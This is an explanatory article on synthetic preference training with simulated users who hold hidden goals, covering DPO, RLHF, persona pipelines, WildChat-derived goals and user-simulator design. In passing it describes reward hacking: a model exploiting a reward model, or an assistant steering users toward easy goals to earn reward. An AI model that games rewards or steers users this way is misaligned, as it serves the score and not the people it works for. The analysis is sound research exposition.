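# Simulated Users with Hidden Goals in Synthetic Preference Training

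## Preference training without a real requester

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, a system that produces text in response to a prompt. Before this stage, the model has mostly learned to continue text from the internet, and it often ignores instructions or invents facts. To correct this, developers have a judge read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, then adjust the model to produce answers like the marked one more often. At first the judges were paid people. Researchers have since built pipelines in which language models write the prompts and answers and judge the answers, because this costs a small fraction of what human labor does.

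A synthetic preference training pipeline has no real requester, meaning a person who makes a request because they want something. One remedy is for developers to invent or borrow a goal and have a language model, playing a user, write a request based on it. The goal is hidden from the assistant being trained, and the judge scores the assistant's answers against it. It is still unclear whether this captures what people want or only a language model's prediction of what they want.

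### How comparisons become training

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is a response. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The winner is usually written *y_w* and the loser *y_l*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main ways of training on such pairs.

The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it begins with a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number *r(x, y)* to each response. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the labels:

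$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards counts. If they are equal, each response has an even chance of winning; a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. Then comes the reinforcement learning (RL). The language model, written π, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts π toward whatever scored well, according to the objective

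$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. Without this penalty, the model could start producing text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best possible π for a given reward has an exact formula: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. One can turn this formula around and express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The rescaling term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimize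 directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. Training uses no separate reward model or RL stage, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with making implementation simpler and training more stable.

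Both methods use *x*, *y_w* and *y_l*, and neither formula has a term for the person who asked. If that person wanted something the prompt does not state, only the label can convey it to the model, so the result depends heavily on who does the labeling and what they know. The reward also represents the request only by the prompt's words, so two people who type the same words for different reasons share a single reward.

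### Labelers who did not write the prompts

Preference training first moved away from the requester with InstructGPT, even though most of the prompts came from real customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. Customers typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's public test interface, and the labelers wrote some themselves. The labelers were about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs, and the team trained a reward model on about 33,000 prompts. The labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

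The contractors, however, were ranking answers to other people's questions. OpenAI asked them to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. In describing how the team measured helpfulness, the paper acknowledges that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so what a user intended may differ from what the labeler thought the user intended. The paper adds that labelers could not see the context in which a prompt or an answer would be used. The team therefore stopped asking them whether an output was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how the output would be used.

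Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and that a separate group who had produced no training data agreed at a similar rate, about 77 percent. These rates measure how consistently outsiders read a prompt, but not how often they misread the customer's intent. Two contractors may both mistake an expert's terse question for a beginner's and give matching labels. Still, a real customer had wanted something, so a labeler's guess could be right or wrong, and in principle someone could have asked the customer.

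### Pipelines in which nobody asked

A fully synthetic pipeline has no real requester to consult. Pipelines reached this point gradually, starting with model-written prompts. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 seed tasks with the help of labmates and had GPT-3 extend the list. At each step, GPT-3 generated new instructions from eight examples, six written by humans and two from its own earlier output. A filter removed any that overlapped too much with an existing instruction, leaving 52,445. The data was meant for imitation training, with one target answer per task and no preference pairs, but it showed that a model could supply the requests. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92 percent described a valid task, while 58 percent came with an acceptable output. Such a check can cover little more than validity, and it can't determine whether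 an answer met the asker's need, because the instructions had no asker.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removed even the seed tasks. A chat model takes its input in a fixed template, with markers that open and close the user's turn. The researchers gave Llama-3-Instruct only the opening marker, and the model, trained to continue whatever text it gets, wrote a user's message. They collected 4 million instructions with responses. To make preference pairs, they selected a small part of the instructions, sampled several responses to each, and used a reward model to score them. The highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest the loser. On the usual tests, a base model trained on Magpie data without any preference pairs performed about as well on some tasks as Meta's official chat version.

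Other pipelines automated the judging but kept at least some human-written prompts, not all of which were sincere requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's assistant to avoid harm by having a model choose the better of two responses according to a short list of written principles. People still labeled responses for helpfulness. Crowdworkers whom Anthropic had paid to elicit harmful replies wrote about 42,000 of the harmlessness prompts, and a language model, shown a few examples, wrote about 140,000 more. A worker who asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi is trying to get a harmful reply and doesn't want the wifi, and a model-written prompt has no human requester at all. This probably does little damage to harmlessness training, because a principle against helping with break-ins applies whoever is asking, but whether an answer is helpful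 depends on the person it is meant to help.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) applied AI judging to helpfulness on a large scale. It gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing collections, and four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. About 20,000 of the instructions came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and many of those users must have really wanted what they asked for. But GPT-4 received only the instruction, the four answers and a scoring guide, with no information about the person. A reward model trained on these scores alone still predicted the choices recorded in four human preference datasets 66.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance.

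### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on human or synthetic preference data. To produce the synthetic data, they first gave an 8-billion-parameter model a persona, a short description of an invented person, and had it write the opening message of a conversation as that person. The same model continued the conversation for one to three turns and wrote two candidate responses to the last message. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared the candidates 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers built a second dataset in a similar way for summarizing forum posts.

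A human-labeled pair costs about $1.30 by the study's estimate, while a synthetic helpfulness pair costs about one cent. Nearly all of the synthetic cost is for labeling, which came to about $1,053, compared with about $16 for generating the helpfulness conversations. A budget of $400 therefore buys about 39,000 synthetic pairs or 307 human-labeled ones.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first to imitate the winning responses and then with DPO. They scored each trained model by its win rate, the share of test prompts on which another AI judge preferred its response to a reference response. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human source. However, adding more synthetic data soon stopped helping, and one model's helpfulness win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 level. The researchers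 attribute this to all the examples coming from one generator and one judge. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, and it never became competitive on summarization.

How far one should trust the win rates depends on the judges, and here the checks are narrower than they may first appear. The labeling judge voted with its own majority 91.9 percent of the time on helpfulness and 88.1 percent on summarization, which shows that it is stable. For the judge that computed the win rates there is also a comparison with people:

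| Agreement on 50 comparisons per task | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two human annotators | 80% | 60% |
| First annotator and AI judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second annotator and AI judge | 76% | 66% |

The judge agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other. But both of those people were study authors who used the same instructions as the judge, and like InstructGPT's contractors, they were reading someone else's conversation.

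The human sources in the comparison have much the same limitation. HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness sources, consists of choices by annotators who followed guidelines. Another source, SHP, infers preferences from the scores that readers gave to comments on Reddit, and training on it made models worse. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that how a preference came about matters at least as much as whether a human was involved. Their result is good evidence that AI judges can replace hired annotators cheaply, but it doesn't show whether either group chooses what a requester would have chosen.

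### Why a goal-blind judge rewards plausibility

The labeling judge in this study is goal-blind, meaning it sees only the conversation and has to guess what the user wanted. Its instruction for helpfulness is to choose the more helpful and honest response. One published sample is a conversation about film lighting that ends with the question of why a crew might not use every type of light in every scene. The winning response is a single sentence about unwanted shadows and reflections. The losing response is longer, discusses mood and the director's vision, and ends in a garbled clause. A student writing an essay on film style might well have found the longer answer more useful despite its ending, while someone with a shoot the next morning might have preferred the short one. The judge had no way to tell these two users apart and could only compare how well each response fitted the text of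 the conversation.

One can write down what a goal-blind judge does at its best. Let *z* stand for a goal and *J(y, z)* for how well response *y* serves it. A judge without access to *z* can still average over the goals that the prompt suggests:

$$J_{\text{blind}}(y, x) = \sum_z p_J(z \mid x)\, J(y, z)$$

Here *p_J(z | x)* is the judge's own assumption about who sends such a prompt and why. The judge picks the response that suits the goal that looks typical, even when the person asking had an unusual one. This description is idealized, and an actual judge may respond to tone or tidiness instead. The problem arises only for some prompts. When somebody asks for the sum of two numbers, the goal is plain from the wording, so the judge can compare responses just as well without being told it.

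A human labeler averages over possible users in much the same way. But in a synthetic pipeline, a model also writes the prompt, so there is no real user who could contradict the judge's assumption about typical users. Training then teaches the assistant to give the answer that one model rates highly for a message that another model was likely to generate.

The fixed-budget pipeline based every opening message on a persona, but the judge's prompt includes only the conversation and the two responses. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) likewise generates each prompt from a persona and then ranks the responses using the prompt alone. Giving the judge the persona would not have been quite enough, because what a nurse wants from a particular answer can't be inferred from her job.

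### Putting the goal first

The remedy is to create the want before the words and to keep a record of it. In order:

1. Draw a hidden goal *z*, a written record of what the simulated user wants.
2. Have a language model, the user simulator, write a request *x* from *z*.
3. Give the assistant *x* but not *z*, and let it produce responses *y*.
4. Score each response with a goal-aware judge, *J(y, z)*, which has the record in front of it.

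The scores yield a winner and a loser, and training proceeds as before. The goal has to be written before the request. If a model wrote the request first, the goal would be a guess at what the request probably meant, much like the guess a goal-blind judge already makes. The assistant is not shown *z* because real users do not attach a statement of their aims, and an assistant trained with one would learn to rely on information it will not have.

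A freelance designer about to sign a contract and a lawyer reviewing one for a client might paste in the same clause, under which one side promises to cover the other's losses, and ask for an explanation in the same words. The designer, a layperson, wants to know in ordinary language what she might have to pay. The lawyer wants to know which losses the clause covers and how it interacts with the contract's cap on liability. A goal-blind judge that treats the layperson as typical will always favor the plain answer. A goal-aware judge will favor the plain answer when the record describes the designer and the technical one when it describes the lawyer. The assistant still receives the same words either way, so it can write for one reader, try to serve both, or ask who the explanation is for.

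A recorded goal again provides a standard for judging answers, but no real person had that goal, as InstructGPT's customers did when they wrote their requests. A model may invent the goal, a model puts it into words, and a model usually decides whether the answer served it, so each step needs checking against people. The first check is whether real people would have these goals. A simulator could produce thousands of designers worried about indemnities and no tenants who just want to know whether they can keep a dog. The second is whether people would ask in the same way, since a real designer might paste in the clause and type "is this normal". The third is whether people shown both answers would prefer the one the judge prefers.

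## Where the hidden goal comes from

Whether real people would have the goals in a training set depends largely on where developers got them. Some pipelines have a language model invent a person and guess what that person would ask. Others start from something a person wrote, such as an article or a detailed description of a photograph, and treat it as what the user wants. Others have a model read real conversations and write down what each user seemed to want. These methods draw on real people to different degrees, but none starts by asking them what they want.

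### Invented people

In 2024, Tao Ge and colleagues released Persona Hub, a collection of short descriptions of people. They produced the descriptions automatically from web data, and the title of their paper puts the number at a billion. Developers use the collection mainly for variety. A model asked to invent thousands of user questions keeps returning to the same few, so developers give it a different occupation or specialty each time as a new starting point.

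Yin and colleagues use Persona Hub in their pipeline, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), which has five steps:

1. Draw a persona at random, for example a political analyst who specializes in El Salvador.
2. Tell the model to guess a prompt that this persona might give it, and to make the prompt informative and specific. Each persona supplies only one prompt.
3. Have the same model write two responses.
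4. Have the same model rank them on relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity.
5. Store the prompt with the winning and the losing response, and train on about 60,000 such records.

Because the judge ranks from the prompt alone, anything the model assumed about the analyst's purposes in step 2 is lost by step 4 unless the model wrote it into the prompt, as it sometimes does. In one published example, the persona is a newly hired general counsel at TurpCo Industries. The prompt repeats that description, then asks for a report on the legal risks the company might face in the next fiscal year. The judge can infer who is asking but has no record of why the lawyer needs the report.

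The judge had little information for comparing the two responses to the TurpCo prompt. One begins with data privacy. The other, which the judge preferred, assumes that TurpCo runs factories and begins with emissions and waste. A real general counsel would know whether TurpCo runs factories, but nobody had decided what the company does, so the judge had no grounds for marking the assumption as an error.

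Personas did make the training data less repetitive. When Yin and colleagues had the model write 10,000 prompts without them, 45.7 percent were repeats, and four nearly identical requests for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* accounted for 744. With personas, 0.7 percent were repeats, all from personas for which the model refused to write a prompt. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the persona-based prompts reached a win rate of 72.3 percent with an AI judge, compared with 62.5 percent without personas. Training on prompts from UltraFeedback, some of which real users had typed, gave 55.8 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute that result to math and reasoning questions that the model could not handle correctly.

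The judge never saw the personas, so the gain of about ten points must have come from the prompts, which were more varied and probably more specific. The gain is weak evidence of whether the answers would have suited a political analyst or a lawyer.

### Finished works

A developer can take the hidden goal from something a person has already finished instead of inventing one. CollabLLM, a method for training assistants over whole conversations, does this with published articles. The simulated user has an article as its goal and asks the assistant for help writing a piece like it, and the judge compares the assistant's draft with the original.

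An article contains much more detail than a one-line persona. A real person chose its argument, examples and tone, and these choices fit together, so a simulated user can answer detailed questions about it consistently. The judge also has a specific text to compare the draft with.

The author, however, never asked an assistant for this article, and probably could not have described it before writing it. A finished text includes decisions the author made late, perhaps after throwing out an earlier version. If a pipeline treats all of them as goals the author had from the start, the simulated user knows what it wants much better than the author did. Comparing a response with the original can also be too strict. Two essays on the same subject may serve the same purpose equally well with different examples, but a judge that looks for resemblance to the original will prefer the one that happens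 to match it.

### Complete descriptions with parts removed

Developers sometimes need to know exactly what a request leaves out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) wanted to train an assistant to ask useful questions before an image generator draws anything. They created requests by removing parts of complete descriptions, so that they could measure how much of the missing information the assistant recovered.

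The descriptions come from DOCCI, a dataset of photographs that human annotators described in great detail. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, splits each description into separate details. For every detail it writes a self-contained sentence, an importance weight *w* between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no question that a judge can later use to check whether the detail is present. The program then picks a random number between 1 and 15 and hides that many details, one at a time. At each draw, the chance of hiding detail *i* is

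$$P(\text{hide } i) = \frac{\max(w_i,\, 0.05)}{\sum_j \max(w_j,\, 0.05)}$$

where the sum runs over the details that are still visible. The floor of 0.05 gives even a trivial detail some chance of disappearing. Finally, the model rewrites the details that remain as a request of one to three sentences. The assistant receives only this request, while the simulated user keeps the full description and answers questions from it.

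One of the test photographs shows a road sign. The resulting request describes an outdoor shot looking up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a large dark pole. It mentions shadows and reflections on the sign, and a light pole in the bottom corner with two birds on it. The request contains 14 details in all, and the program hid eight more:

| Hidden detail | Importance |
|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 |
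| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 |
| The sign has a black outline | 0.7 |
| The background is a blue sky | 0.7 |
| The light pole extends to the left | 0.7 |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 |
| The two birds sit apart from each other | 0.6 |
| There is a tree in the scene | 0.5 |

In any given draw, the procedure was 1.8 times as likely to hide the horse and buggy as the tree, because it deliberately hides important details more often. People who write their own requests are probably less likely to leave out the main subject than other details. Someone who wanted a picture of this sign would surely start with the horse and buggy, and be unlikely to mention shadows and reflections while leaving out the horse. Pranav M R and colleagues themselves write that people's omissions are not random and often involve what seems obvious to them.

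This mismatch may do little harm when the aim is to teach an assistant to ask questions, since every request has gaps worth asking about. But the assistant could also learn to use its first question to ask about the main subject, which most real users would already have stated. The team later tested the assistant with people who wrote their own requests, so the redacted requests are not the team's only evidence.

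Another difficulty is that the importance weights depend on what the picture is for. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more than the food. A DOCCI description doesn't include a purpose, so the model has to assign the weights without one. It gave the spacing of the birds a weight of 0.6, but someone making a leaflet about road safety would presumably not care about the birds.

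The real person behind such a goal is an annotator who described a photograph for a dataset. The annotator's observations are genuine, but they are not a request for a picture. The selection of descriptions also favors demanding users. Pranav M R and colleagues started with 2,000 descriptions and dropped the 1,521 that had fewer than 20 details. The remaining 479 have 20 to 45 details each, more than most people have in mind when they ask for a picture.

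### Goals read out of real conversations

Conversation logs have an advantage over personas and captions because many of the people in them were trying to get something. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, take their goals from WildChat-1M, a corpus of conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They have another model, Qwen3-32B, read each full conversation and write a short summary of the user's high-level intent. The summary then serves as the hidden goal for the user simulator and the judges.

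A published sample shows how much such a summary can leave out. A person asked an assistant to turn "the following website" into a PDF but gave no address. The assistant listed the steps for converting a website. When the person replied, "Can you do that for me?", the assistant apologized and explained that it was a text-based AI, and the conversation ended there. According to the summary, the user was chatting with an assistant to convert a website into PDF format.

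The summary is accurate but omits the most informative thing the person revealed, that they wanted the assistant to do the conversion. A judge that has only the summary could give a high score to a clear list of steps, even though the person had already received one and found it insufficient. The summary also doesn't indicate that the person left without a PDF. WildChat includes an encrypted IP address for each user, so researchers can group one person's conversations, but they can't use it to ask the person what they meant.

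Summarizing a conversation after it ends also causes a problem when the conversation has changed direction. For example, someone might complain about their job, get a suggestion to look for another one, and end up revising a cover letter. A model that reads the whole exchange may well record the goal as writing a cover letter. A simulated user with that goal would ask for the letter in its first message, so the assistant in training would never practice responding to someone who has only a complaint. The original assistant's suggestion also helped produce this goal. Goals taken from logs may therefore reflect what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 steered people toward, as well as what people wanted at the start.

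The logs do not represent everyone either. Suh and colleagues began with 837,989 conversations, from which the corpus's publishers had already removed toxic ones. They removed duplicates, leaving 826,319, and then kept only the English conversations, leaving 474,405. To filter out text that people copy and paste, they also dropped every conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the corpus. This left 301,396 conversations. A copied prompt can still express a real and common want, so the filter makes the goals more varied but distorts how often each kind occurs. In a later, larger version of WildChat, the same filter removed about three quarters of the English conversations.

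Even so, only logs, among these sources, contain some evidence of what a requester wanted beyond the opening message. In the PDF conversation, the second message corrects the most natural reading of the first. Using the extraction prompt to collect the user's corrections and complaints, as well as a general intent, might preserve more of this evidence.

### Whether synthetic users resemble real ones

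SAO's repetition rates show that personas make prompts less alike, but varied prompts aren't necessarily typical of what people ask. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, provide some evidence on the kinds of people that synthetic preferences imply. They scored the 1,000 synthetic user preferences in PrefEval, an existing dataset, on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Very few preferences expressed low conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness or low neuroticism. A developer who drew goals from PrefEval would get few users who are careless, outgoing, disagreeable or calm.

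Real people are not spread evenly over these traits either, and the comparison does not include a human population. The result therefore shows that some kinds of user are scarce in PrefEval, but not how far their share differs from that in the real population. PrefEval was not designed for studying personality, so the skew is probably a side effect of how its preferences were generated and filtered.

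Zhao and colleagues then built a balanced set, with 120 pairs of preferences and multiple-choice questions for the high end and the low end of each trait. They recruited 15 annotators and gave each one items matching their dominant trait. Judging by what they would choose for themselves, the annotators approved of the option marked correct 91 percent of the time. So the synthetic preferences are at least plausible to people who have the trait.

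Two other results suggest that they may also be stereotyped. In one test, a model saw five preferences that shared the relevant trait but came from other subjects, then chose among four options without seeing the preference that decided the question. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the option marked correct 99.25 percent of the time. The human annotators, who could see the deciding preference, chose that option only 78.2 percent of the time. They agreed closely with one another, so they must often have rejected the marked answer together.

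This comparison is rough because the people and the model did not answer the same sample of questions. Zhao and colleagues treat the model's near-perfect score as proof that models can reason well about personality when they have clean information. But the score would be the same if the invented users were more consistent than real people are. A real introvert may love a particular annual party, but a preference generated to express introversion is unlikely to include that kind of exception.

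Models may also misjudge people when reading preferences instead of writing them, which matters when goals are extracted from logs. Zhao and colleagues had a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, name the trait behind stated preferences, and it was right 54.5 percent of the time overall. It always identified the high end of the traits, but its accuracy on the low end ranged from 0 to 40 percent. Its accuracy rose to 85.7 percent when it read answer choices with no user attached.

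Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to social desirability, the tendency to describe people in flattering terms, which they think models acquire from preference training. This explanation fits low agreeableness well but neuroticism less well, because the model still identified high neuroticism, the unflattering end. The results would fit about as well if the model tended to answer "high" whenever the text concerned a user. The model that summarized WildChat for Suh and colleagues is much larger than Gemma-3-4B-IT, so it may not make the same errors at the same rate. It is still worth checking whether its summaries make users seem more orderly or agreeable than their messages do.

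Personas that describe only a person's manner seem to add little variety in what that person cares about. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied sales calls in which a food-delivery platform tries to sign up restaurant owners and couriers for paid promotions or bonus programs. They compared an earlier simulator, whose personas contained only outward traits, with their own, whose simulated users also have hidden concerns. They sampled 500 calls to merchants from each:

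| | Outward traits only | With hidden concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct topics | 8 | 72 |
| Share of the three commonest topics | 56.2% | 14.4% |
| Calls where the final decision had a visible reason | 71.4% | 94.8% |

The last row is based on the majority vote of three specialists who did not know which simulator had produced a call. Users in the earlier simulator often ended a call after exchanges with almost no content, and accepted or refused for no apparent reason.

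Some of the improvement follows directly from how Zhang and colleagues built their simulator. They and specialists from the platform wrote a bank of 89 concerns for merchants and 78 for couriers. Each simulated user gets three to six of these, drawn uniformly at random, which almost guarantees a wide range of topics. Uniform sampling also makes a concern that one merchant in a thousand has appear about as often as one that nearly all merchants share. The team used more than 100,000 records of real calls to calibrate the simulated users' language, pacing and reactions, but not how often each concern appears.

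### Wants that form during a conversation

All of these methods assume that a complete goal exists before the first message. A long-standing objection is that people often work out what they want while talking about it. The information scientist Robert Taylor described this process in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). In his account, a need begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words, then becomes an ill-defined idea, and then a clear question. The person adapts that question to what they think the library can provide before asking it. Part of the librarian's job is to work back from the adapted question to the need behind it.

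A recorded goal corresponds at best to Taylor's clear question, and many people start a conversation before they have one. Suppose a woman asks for help with a speech for a colleague's retirement. She has no opinion about whether it should be funny until she reads a funny draft and realizes it is wrong for him. If a pipeline took the finished speech as her goal, the record would call for a serious tone from the start, and the judge would count the funny draft as a failure, although she found out what she wanted by reading it. Training on such records could discourage an assistant from offering rough drafts or alternatives, even where these would help most.

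A fixed record also doesn't cover every question the assistant might ask. In the image task, the simulated user states no preference when asked about something the description leaves out. Pranav M R and colleagues audited the simulator's answers to two trained assistants and found that 15 percent and 17 percent stated no preference for this reason. A real person who had never considered the question might well form a preference on hearing it. The paper acknowledges this limitation, noting that its task gives people a stable target and that delegation often involves "uncertain or evolving preferences".

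How much the objection matters depends on the task. A person who wants a website as a PDF knows this before typing, and the conversation is unlikely to change it. With speeches, holiday plans and career decisions, people may work out what they want as they talk, and an assistant that can ask questions or propose options is probably most valuable for these tasks.

One reply, used in Zhang and colleagues' simulator, is to give the simulated user a layered goal and a state that changes over the conversation. Each profile has a background, a manner of speaking and a set of hidden concerns, which may be financial, psychological or operational. Each concern includes a point of resistance, the conditions under which an agent can resolve it, and a list of harmful moves, such as overpromising. For example, a restaurant owner might doubt that a paid promotion will bring in enough orders to cover its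 cost.

During the call, the simulator tracks whether each concern is unresolved, partly addressed, or resolved, and keeps a number for how willing the user is to accept. Under fixed rules, this number rises substantially only when the agent resolves a concern, and it falls when the agent makes one of the harmful moves. The user can accept only after the agent has dealt with enough of the concerns.

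This is more realistic than a user who reveals everything in the first message, since people often give their real reasons for hesitating only when somebody asks. But it only partly answers the objection, because the user's willingness changes while the concerns stay fixed from before the call begins. They can only move toward resolution, and nothing the agent mentions can create a new one. The simulator therefore represents a person who is slow to say what is on their mind, while Taylor was describing people who don't yet know it themselves.

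The sales setting also changes what the hidden record is about. The user, a restaurant owner, did not ask for anything, and the call serves the platform's aim. Training gives the agent a reward of +1 if the user accepts and −1 if the user refuses, so the user's concerns count as obstacles to remove. Refusing is never treated as the right outcome for any user. The penalty for over-promising offers some protection, but the hidden record still doesn't describe what the user wants.

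To answer the objection fully, a simulator would have to let the conversation change the user's goal. The judge would then have to choose between scoring against the goal at the start and the goal at the end. If only the final goal counted, an assistant could earn reward by steering users toward whatever was easiest to provide. Keeping the goal fixed prevents this, even though it misrepresents many conversations.

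Even with a detailed record, a simulated user's behavior depends heavily on the model that plays it. Zhang and colleagues gave the same profiles and instructions to several language models and found that some were far harder to persuade than others. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the merchant, the two agents they had not yet trained got almost no acceptances.

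## How the simulated user turns the goal into messages

A user simulator writes the user's side of a conversation from a hidden goal. It opens with an incomplete request, answers the assistant's questions, reacts to drafts, and stops when the assistant has met the goal. The hard part is expressing the goal without revealing it all at once. If the opening message states the whole goal, the assistant has nothing left to find out, and training can't reward it for asking a good question. If the messages don't match the goal, the judge scores the assistant against something the simulated user never expressed.

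Most developers use a role-played simulator, an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user. Others build a trained simulator by fine-tuning a model on messages that real users wrote.

### CollabLLM's role-play prompt

CollabLLM's simulated user is role-played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, print the prompt they gave it for the document-writing task. The model sees the conversation so far, an optional writing prompt that describes the user's intent completely, and the published article that serves as the goal. From the article, it has to work out what length, structure and style to ask for. Wu and colleagues add these instructions:

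- Stay in character as a human user with a consistent personality.
- Make little effort. Early messages should be vague, such as a bare request for an essay on climate change with no length or period.
- Reflect the user's knowledge, so that someone who knows little about the subject may miss an incorrect statement.
- Make occasional mistakes, such as a misspelling or the year 2099 in place of 2009.
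- Mention personal preferences, such as a liking for short answers in bullet points.
- Keep to the task and avoid small talk.

Before each message, the model notes the assistant's current solution and writes out its reasoning about whether the document is satisfactory and, if not, how it differs from the article. The model must supply details when the assistant asks for them, but must not copy from the writing prompt or the article. When the assistant has met the goal or seems unable to help further, the model outputs a fixed phrase that ends the conversation.

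Some of these instructions conflict with the goal. A simulated user whose article is a long essay in flowing prose might ask for bullet points, because the prompt gives that as an example of a preference. An assistant that complied would write something less like the article and lose reward. The user's deliberate mistakes can also lead the assistant away from the article. If the user gives a year as 2099, the assistant can learn something useful by questioning it, but no assistant could notice a wrong year for a private event in the article.

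Because the simulator has the finished article, it can also identify exactly what is wrong with a draft, while a person might only feel that the opening doesn't work. The prompt doesn't limit how much detail the simulator can give in answer to one question. If the assistant asks what each paragraph should cover, the simulator can paraphrase the whole article without breaking the rule against copying.

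### Answering only what the assistant asks

A stricter design fixes in advance what each question can reveal. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes one for VagueBench, a test of how well assistants draw out missing information. The simulated user has hidden intents and hidden details, each with trigger keywords. When a question matches an item's keywords in meaning, the simulator reveals that item in a short sentence. For example, if the assistant asks whether the user wants restaurant recommendations, the simulator confirms it and asks for a few. When nothing matches, it deflects without giving a clue. It reveals each item only once, but if a question covers both the city and the occasion, it answers both.

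*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of assistants that serve one user over a long period, restricts its simulator for a similar reason. A simulator that gives away a preference makes the task easier, so a high score no longer shows that the assistant inferred it. Where an assistant may ask for more information, the possible answers are written in advance.

Rules like these let developers trace each requirement the assistant discovers to the question that revealed it. They also make the simulated user unusually guarded. Someone planning a birthday dinner may well answer a question about the city with "Leeds, and my mum can't do stairs". Training only with the guarded user would encourage an assistant to ask about every possible requirement, because that user never volunteers one. CollabLLM's looser prompt allows remarks like the one about stairs, but gives developers less control over when they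 appear.

### Leaking the goal and drifting from it

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly simulated users reveal their goals compared with real users in a later version of WildChat. They split each user's goal into one to seven sub-goals and recorded when each appeared in the conversation. Real users covered 56 percent of their sub-goals in the first message, while assistant models prompted to act as users covered 70 to 77 percent.

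The human figure probably understates how much people say at the start, because Gul and colleagues removed every conversation with only one user message, which excludes people who typed a complete request and left with the answer. Even the people who sent more messages stated over half of what they wanted in the first one. A prompt that makes every user vague, as CollabLLM's does, may therefore make simulated users say too little at the start.

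Telling a model to reveal its goal gradually does not reliably make it do so. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gave 100 goals from a collection of task-oriented dialogues to Qwen 3.5 9B and told it to reveal each one gradually. Its opening messages scored only 1.30 for information pacing, a measure that is low when a user reveals too much at once. Shifting the model's internal activations away from the assistant role while it wrote raised the score to 3.08. This suggests that the model reveals too much at once partly because of its assistant training, which favors complete answers.

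The opposite failure is drift, in which the simulator stops pursuing its goal. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) calls this goal misalignment and finds that current simulators struggle to follow a goal over many turns. It proposes keeping a running record of the user's progress toward the goal, much as Zhang and colleagues' sales simulator tracks which concerns the agent has resolved.

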